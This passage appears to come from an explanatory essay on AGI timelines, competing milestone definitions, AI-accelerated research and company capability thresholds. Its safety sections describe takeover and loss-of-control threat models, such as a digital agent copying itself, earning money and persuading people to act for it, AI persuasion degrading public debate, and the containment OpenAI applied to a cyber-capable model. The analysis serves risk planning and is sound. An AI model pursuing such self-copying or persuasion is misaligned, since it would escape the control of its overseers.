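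Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of the same question and combines the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, a median of 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The combined median is a better summary than 2047 or 2116 alone if respondents had the same event in mind for both questions, but if they meant different events, it doesn't estimate the date of either one.

### Could a digital worker come before a competent robot?

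The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 22. The mathematics came first, as AI now produces work of that standard, such as September's result on gaps between prime numbers, while robots still fail most unfamiliar tabletop tasks.

The ordering rule doesn't apply to wiring and theorems, because neither ability requires the other. It applies to the three milestones only because all three include movement. Without movement, human-level practical AI would be a digital worker that finds, plans and finishes open-ended work through a computer. It would not need to handle objects, so it could arrive before general-purpose multimodal AI, which must handle them about as well as a person does. Weak generalized AI would still come first, but only because clumsy robots are enough for it and already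 exist.

Many forecasters now date something like this digital worker. The AGI in LEAP's question covers only non-physical work, and the AI Futures Project's most advanced stages cover cognitive tasks. The best-known example is "powerful AI", a term from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes his description:

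- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.
- It can use everything available to a person working remotely, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can take on a task lasting hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
- Its developer can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

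Amodei summarized powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is closest to human-level practical AI, but it performs at a much higher level and has no body. It could direct a laboratory experiment, but people or machines there would have to carry it out.

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Later that year, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, turned Anthropic's description of powerful AI into testable claims. Powerful AI should be able to automate virtually all AI research and development, most remote scientific research at any given company, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction would be wrong. Redwood put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

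It also worked out that, on the way, AI would need to succeed at most engineering tasks that take someone at an AI company a day by March 2026, and most of those that take many months by September. OpenAI's figures fall far short, since its agents finished 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that researchers gave them in October. Anthropic's agents may be better, and the two measures are not identical, but differences in measurement can't explain a gap between one day and many months.

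Redwood's own extrapolation was too cautious, though. It expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This faster progress is on tidy software tasks, and work inside companies is behind Anthropic's schedule.

A digital worker is still likely to arrive before a robot with ordinary human skill, partly because better intelligence would not solve every problem robots have. A person steering a robot by remote control already supplies human-level intelligence, yet few employers hire people in low-wage countries to operate robots in high-wage ones. Robots must therefore also need better hands, better touch sensors and lower prices. The order could be reversed, though, if robots became good at each physical task under instruction while digital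 agents still needed someone to catch their errors.

### Would automated research close the gaps?

The gap between the two Metaculus medians narrowed from 74 months in mid-October 2025 to 56 in June 2026 and 38 by October 2026. The general AI date moved almost three years earlier, while the weakly general date moved only a month later. The gap between HLMI and full automation also shrank, from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023, but this was because respondents cut their expected wait for both milestones by a little over a third.

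The main argument for further compression is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The estimate rests on 11 weeks of work, in which a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

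Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model put AGI around 2050, but she now takes much earlier dates seriously. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when the pace of progress doubles and AI plausibly caused the doubling. The company said in a securities filing that it might be about to reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

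A simple formula shows what such a speed-up could do to a gap. Let R be the years of research that the gap would take at the old pace, k the new speed of research, and F the years that research cannot shorten, for instance because people must build factories or run trials. If the two kinds of work follow one another, then:

length of gap = R / k + F

| A gap that was once 10 years | k = 1.4 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
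|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years of research | 7.1 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 6 years of research, 4 fixed | 8.3 years | 7 years | 4.6 years |
| 2 years of research, 8 fixed | 9.4 years | 9 years | 8.2 years |

If k starts at 2 and doubles every year, ten years' worth of research takes about 2 years and 2 months. This is why Lifland and colleagues can expect the best human researchers to become obsolete in 2027 and still give AI a good chance of matching top experts at virtually everything cognitive before 2028. They think the gap between these two stages consists almost entirely of research.

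Much of the disagreement is about the three quantities in the formula. The value of k is uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check the reasoning well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. News coverage also overstated the scope of the finding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's estimate covers only progress on well-defined tasks.

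That restriction matters because most of the work that separates a capable tool from an unaided worker is poorly defined. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. According to 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, he is most uncertain about whether AI will remain much better at work that is easy to check than at work that is "fuzzy". If it does, research could advance quickly on whatever a computer can check while judgement improves slowly.

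Reliability could lag for a similar reason. A research team can run an agent many times and throw away the failures, so unreliable agents can still speed up research, while a shop that runs an agent has to deal with each mistake. But faster research could also make agents more reliable, and the best score in Epoch AI's test based on its own staff's work rose from 65% to 82% in a month.

Epoch AI compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later, and the two groups predicted AI progress in 2025 about equally well. Past forecasts therefore don't help us decide which group to trust. Benchmark results in a single year may not depend much on the assumptions that put the groups' HLMI dates so far apart.

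### Factories, laws and deliberate delay

Physical work has the largest fixed part. Progress in robotics depends on high-quality training data and on combining large models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026). Even a perfect robot design would need factories. Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. A new factory takes six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more in the West. The tightest bottleneck is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current world output of these gears would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year.

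They also imagine that demand for capable robots surges at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, they think, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Billions of people do physical work, and at 10 million robots a year, building even a billion would take a century, or nearly seven years if output doubled every year.

These limits affect how soon robots could replace workers, but they hardly affect the milestone, which a single competent system would meet. Their main effect on it is through training data, since more robots at work would produce more data. Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion. They accept that robots able to build robots would shorten the schedule, but only after people had deployed large numbers of them.

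In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) extends the point about deployment to all kinds of work. He takes the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This is compatible with Cotra's extrapolation, at least for a while, because she is describing what AI may be able to do rather than what happens to jobs. The two views would conflict if superintelligent systems could also remove the obstacles to their own use, a possibility that Sarma and colleagues raise.

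Laws can lengthen different gaps depending on what they restrict. A rule that only a licensed person may drive a truck or sign off a building delays deployment but not the capability itself. A limit on training new models would delay the capability too. Support for such limits is no longer rare among AI researchers. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half of those surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

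Lifland and colleagues based their dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows progress by much, but they published the dates partly to argue for a pause. Irving also wants to slow development now. If governments or companies took this advice, the milestones would come later than forecast, partly because of the forecasts themselves.

### A region with unclear borders

The exact definition of AGI matters only as we get close to it, somewhat as the exact border of a region matters only to people nearby. Someone in Sydney planning a trip to the Alps does not need to know exactly where the mountains begin, but a driver an hour from the foothills might want to know whether the foothills count.

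The Metaculus dates fit this comparison. In 2020, users expected weakly general AI in about 31 years and general AI in about 50, so the choice of definition made the wait roughly 60% longer. By October 2026, the waits were 11 months and 49 months, so the second was more than four times as long as the first. The gap between the two dates had shrunk from about 19 years to about three, but it had become a much larger share of the time left.

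Toner, an AI policy researcher, similarly compares AGI to a cloud that has a clear shape from a distance but looks fuzzy close up. One of her readers objected that some of the fuzziness is deliberate, because AGI used to mean something very hard and very impressive, and people now stretch the term so they can claim it has arrived. Both explanations probably apply to the quarrel over Astra. This limits what anyone can infer from the quarrel, since people may dispute the definition because AGI is close or because they would benefit from changing it.

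## Which milestone matters most for safety?

Alexey Turchin, a researcher at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, has argued since 2018 that safety planners pay too much attention to when AGI will probably arrive. He wants them to prepare for the earliest date when AI could plausibly cause a global catastrophe. That date may come before any system reaches full human level, while people still disagree about what counts as AGI.

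### Planning for the earliest date

*Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) compares predicting dangerous AI to predicting when a bridge will collapse. The people responsible for the bridge need to know how soon it might collapse, and the average time is of little use. If researchers plan to finish their safety work by the median date for AGI, there is an even chance that AGI will come first.

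An earliest date needs a probability attached, because there is a tiny chance that dangerous AI will arrive tomorrow. Turchin mainly uses 10%, and he argues that the chance of dangerous AI reaches that level before 2030. Elsewhere he proposes 5% as the most risk that planners should accept. He applies both thresholds to AI Impacts' 2016 survey, in which the chance of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year at first. At that rate it reaches 5% in four years and 10% in eight, whereas the survey's median was 45 years away. Choosing between 5% and 10% therefore matters far less than using either one instead of the median.

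His first version, *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, written in 2018, placed the danger in the next 10 to 20 years. Reviewers had advised him to remove specific dates in case they encouraged governments to pursue AI. By 2021 he thought this no longer mattered, since governments were already committed to pursuing it.

Forecasters who disagree about a milestone's median date may still agree about the date to prepare for. For example, the three forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave median dates for an Automated Coder that were more than two years apart, but their 10% dates were within five months of each other.

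Turchin acknowledges that rushing to prepare for the earliest date can damage slower work that has a better overall chance of success. He expected quick attempts to ban AI to fail and to harm long-term research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want. If most of the probability lies after 2040, planners who use all their resources preparing for 2028 will have few left when they need them. His argument is strongest as a case for having some protection ready early.

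### Danger below human level

Turchin defines dangerous AI by its ability to cause a global catastrophe. Such a system need not be an AGI and might fail a Turing test. He describes three forms:

- An AI that acts independently in the world and can beat people in most conflicts.
- An AI that greatly speeds up the development of weapons of mass destruction, even if it only answers questions.
- A state that combines AI with mass surveillance, military planning and the weapons it already has.

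Only the first form requires an AI with high autonomy. In the third form, the state supplies the data, money and weapons, so the AI needs less ability of its own.

Turchin adds that the ability needed to cause a catastrophe falls over time. Better laboratory tools, for example, make dangerous work easier for people and AI alike. Once AI's rising ability reaches the required level, a catastrophe is possible but need not happen, just as global nuclear war has been possible for decades without happening. The same tools can also improve defences, so the required ability may not fall steadily.

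Turchin's "robotic brain" is a stage on the way to full AGI. Of the three milestones, it is closest to general-purpose multimodal AI, but its range of tasks is narrower. It would control a household robot, understand spoken or written commands in context, model its surroundings from sensor data and keep the robot walking. His test is whether it can prepare breakfast. He thought developers could build it by combining known methods, though getting it to match people about 99.9% of the time might take years longer. It could help its developers improve it but could not improve itself alone.

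Turchin did not expect the danger to start with the robotic brain, which he thought might even make a fairly safe robot soldier. He thought a narrow AI for biological research, by contrast, could be dangerous in the hands of terrorists. In 2021, he expected the first dangerous AI in about five years and AI that could improve itself independently in about ten.

He also called the path to a robotic brain over those five years "pretty straightforward", which was too optimistic. Robots can make espresso in 2026, but none can reliably make breakfast in a kitchen it has never seen. AI has advanced faster in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest risk rating for that one ability. This fits Turchin's claim that a specific danger can arrive before a competent household robot, although the rating does not mean Astra could cause a global catastrophe.

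### How has Turchin's evidence held up?

Turchin relied mainly on five kinds of evidence, which he called partly independent.

| Evidence | What he inferred in 2021 | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | enough to match a human brain in the 2020s | plausible, but a weak guide to ability |
| Performance of neural networks | roughly human level around 2025 | largely right for language, wrong for movement |
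| Expert surveys | about a 10% chance of AGI before 2030 | later surveys gave earlier dates |
| Long-run historical acceleration | a break around 2025 to 2030 | several of the predicted dates have passed |
| Our position in the history of AI research | AI around 2030 | speculative, as he said himself |

The argument from computing power depends heavily on how much computation the brain performs. Turchin cites estimates from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, so the highest is more than 300 billion times the lowest. For safety, he chose 10¹⁶, near the low end, which the supercomputer Summit had already passed in 2018. Human-level AI did not follow immediately, and Turchin had warned that a machine with enough computing power would still need extensive training.

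His predictions about language models were the most accurate. He wrote that GPT-3 could not itself be an AGI, but that developers could extend such models with larger memories, vision or control of a robot. Developers have since done all three. His prediction that self-driving cars would be the most direct route to near-human AI was less accurate, since Astra came from language models.

The historical evidence is the weakest. One pattern he used, from the physicist Alexander Panov, treats history as a series of revolutions, with each interval 2.67 times shorter than the one before. The intervals shrink so fast that infinitely many revolutions fit before a fixed date:

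final date = last revolution + last interval / (2.67 − 1)

With revolutions in 1830 and 1950, the formula gives about 2022. Turchin then used 1991 and 2012 instead, which gives 2024.6. Both dates have passed, as has Friday 13 November 2026, when a 1960 model by Heinz von Foerster predicted that the human population would approach infinity. Turchin included that prediction in his table although he knew that population growth had stopped following the model in the 1960s.

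The last kind of evidence uses anthropic reasoning, which treats the present as a random moment in the history of AI research. That history was 67 years old in 2018, so it would have an even chance of ending within another 67 years, by 2085. Turchin then divided the wait by ten because the number of researchers had grown tenfold, and got 2025. But ten times as many researchers do not produce ten times as much progress, and he acknowledged that new ideas bring diminishing returns.

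His 10% estimate is therefore based mostly on surveys and on progress in neural networks. No single outcome can show that a 10% chance was wrong, and 2030 is still three years away. Even without the other evidence, a serious chance of an early date would be enough reason to prepare early.

### Other ways to choose the milestone

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, chose a milestone by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

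- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop a technology that people later credit with driving such a change.
- It can do, unaided and at about human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016.
- It takes the form of surveillance, autonomous weapons or another AI technology that itself drives the change.

Karnofsky wanted a looser term than AGI because a system might transform the world through a few abilities while lacking many others. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, based partly on long discussions with three technical advisers, including Dario Amodei. Judging AI by its effects is an older idea. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, discussed advanced AI in purely economic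 terms in 1965.

A milestone defined by AI's effects may come too late to serve as a warning, because the economy could change years after AI becomes capable of changing it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten. Karnofsky's detailed definition partly avoids this problem, since its first two conditions concern what AI can do.

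In *The date of AI Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the important date is the "point of no return", after which people trying to reduce AI risk can no longer do much about it. This could be years before an AI controls anything. In one of his examples, a superhuman agent is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rival developers will soon release their own. In another, weak and narrow AI systems earn so much money that slowing development becomes politically impossible. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has damaged public debate so badly that governments cannot take the risk seriously.

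Kokotajlo's date is the most relevant for deciding when to act, but it is the hardest to observe. People could pass it without noticing, and no test of a model could show that they had, because the date depends on laws, money and public opinion as well as AI.

Anthony Aguirre sees the greatest danger in AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The *Executive summary* of his 2025 essay, Keep the Future Human, defines AGI by these three properties, which correspond closely to autonomy, breadth and performance level. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three at or above the level of top human experts, by limiting computing power and imposing strict legal liability. Developers whose systems lack one of the properties would face lighter liability. He favours "Tool AI", which can be very capable but stays under human control, much as Drexler's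 services would.

Aguirre also doubts that there is a single "human level". Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* distinguishes AI that performs like an average person from AI that performs like an expert, and uses "full" AGI only for a system that can do nearly all human intellectual work autonomously at expert level or above.

### Three systems that separate the definitions

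These four approaches often agree about a superhuman AI that acts alone. They disagree more about systems that have some of its properties:

- **An adviser** knows more than the best scientists in every field, but only answers questions.
- **An ordinary worker** does physical and office jobs unaided, about as well as an average person and at about the same cost.
- **A specialist intruder** breaks into well-protected computers unaided and can do nothing else.

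| System | Turchin: dangerous? | Karnofsky: transformative? | Kokotajlo: past the point of no return? | Aguirre: all three properties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | yes, if it helps someone build such weapons | yes, if it speeds up science enough | depends on how people use it | no, it lacks autonomy |
| Ordinary worker | perhaps, if copies spread out of control | yes, through the jobs it can do | perhaps, if the economy comes to depend on it | no, it is below expert level |
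| Specialist intruder | yes, if the damage could be global | only if it drives a historic change | depends on the damage and the response | no, it lacks generality |

The adviser is the hardest case for Aguirre. Turchin imagines a completely benign AI that answers any question, including how to make a weapon from easily available parts, and observes that it would be dangerous if reckless people used it. Aguirre worries about AI spreading the ability to make weapons, but his three-part definition does not cover this system, which lacks autonomy. That lack may also be temporary, so a regulator would have to check that neither the developer nor a user could easily turn the system into an agent.

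If the adviser doubled or tripled the speed of science, it might well cause a new industrial revolution and so meet Karnofsky's first definition. It would not meet the scientific condition in his second definition, because people would still have to choose the questions and run the experiments.

An AI with the ability of an ordinary worker would be a human-level practical AI, but it meets Karnofsky's definition more clearly than Turchin's. If it were affordable, it could change the economy without any single machine being able to cause a catastrophe. Turchin would be concerned about the number of copies, since billions of them could form an economy that outcompetes the human one.

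None of the three milestones is a good warning of misuse by people. AI abilities are uneven, so a dangerous ability could be far above human level long before a system qualifies as general-purpose multimodal AI. For example, a system that struggles to make breakfast with a robot body could still give dangerous advice on breaking into computers.

Human-level practical AI is the milestone most closely tied to loss of control, because it is the only one that requires a system to choose and pursue goals without help. The version without a body is the better one to watch, since a digital agent could copy itself, earn money and persuade people to do physical work even if robots were still clumsy. Weak generalized AI matters least for either risk, and the systems that meet it today are dangerous mainly because of abilities the milestone doesn't require.

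### If risk rises gradually, why have thresholds?

A critic could reject all these milestones by arguing that risk grows with each ability and each new use, and that no single point separates safe systems from dangerous ones. Kokotajlo concedes much of this, accepting that people may lose influence over several years and that the loss may already have begun. On that view, the idea of a point of no return simplifies a long decline, and looking for the exact date could distract people from losses they can still prevent.

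Gradual progress can still be very fast. In Tom Davidson's model, discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. If the pace were steady, a government that waited until AI could do half of all jobs would have less than two years before it could do the rest.

Thresholds are useful because someone has to decide when to spend money on security or delay a release. Speed limits work the same way. Driving does not suddenly become dangerous at one particular speed, but drivers and police need a limit to know what to do. The objection to thresholds is much stronger against a single threshold for AGI, which would lump together abilities that arrive years apart.

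### How companies set capability thresholds

Leading AI companies have mostly set separate thresholds for separate dangers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company introduced in 2023, rates models in cybersecurity, in biological and chemical risk, and in AI self-improvement. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company has used two levels since April 2025:

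| Level | What the model could do | When safeguards must be in place |
|---|---|---|
| High | amplify existing routes to severe harm | before release |
| Critical | create unprecedented new routes to severe harm | during development as well |

Rating each risk separately can show differences that a single AGI threshold would hide. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol and its two sister models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but found that none of them reached High in self-improvement.

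OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model qualifies for this rating if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

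Both conditions require high performance and autonomy, but neither requires breadth, so the specialist intruder would qualify even though it could not hold a conversation. Nobody had to settle whether Astra was an AGI before OpenAI acted on the rating. The company isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and added monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

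Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the policy originally defined capability levels and the protections each would require. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, and these helped shape California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

Specific thresholds have proved hard to apply too. Anthropic (2026) said that version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February, responded to shortcomings as well as successes. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that Anthropic had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. By July, Anthropic's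 *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) emphasized regular risk reports with outside review and covered the old safety levels in an appendix.

This partly concedes the gradual view, since a report can describe a risk that has grown without crossing a threshold. But Anthropic has kept some thresholds, including the one for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Without any threshold, the company could report a growing danger and carry on.

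Companies also control how they respond when their systems cross a threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. A well-defined threshold does little good if the company that crosses it can change what it is then required to do.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI depended on when AGI arrived. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six-member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reported that the board of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the AGI system.

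The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is open to dispute, which matters when billions of dollars depend on it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes reports of a 2023 agreement that used a financial test instead, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could check that more easily, but it is useless for safety because a harmless product might earn the money, and a dangerous model would earn nothing if the company never sold it.

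OpenAI's power to declare AGI also gave it leverage. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. On 28 October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. The panel made it harder for one side to decide alone, but the experts would still have needed to settle what counts as AGI.

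In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with fixed dates.

| Microsoft's rights | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Licence for models and products | through 2032, including models after AGI | through 2032, no longer exclusive |
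| Rights to confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not mentioned in the announcement |
| Exclusive cloud access to OpenAI's models through its programming interface | until AGI | ended; OpenAI may use any cloud provider |

The revenue payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. The companies did not say so in the announcement, but Brockman said in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract, which supports Willison's reading.

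The April change came just over four months before OpenAI released Astra and welcomed people to "the AGI era". Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI that the panel upheld would have ended Microsoft's revenue share, reportedly about 20%. After the change, Brockman could say he believed OpenAI had reached AGI without costing Microsoft anything.

The old contract gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist. A safety law that applied only to AGI would instead give developers a reason to deny having built it, because admitting it would bring new restrictions. A company could advertise a model as a breakthrough while telling the regulator that it was not general enough to count as AGI.
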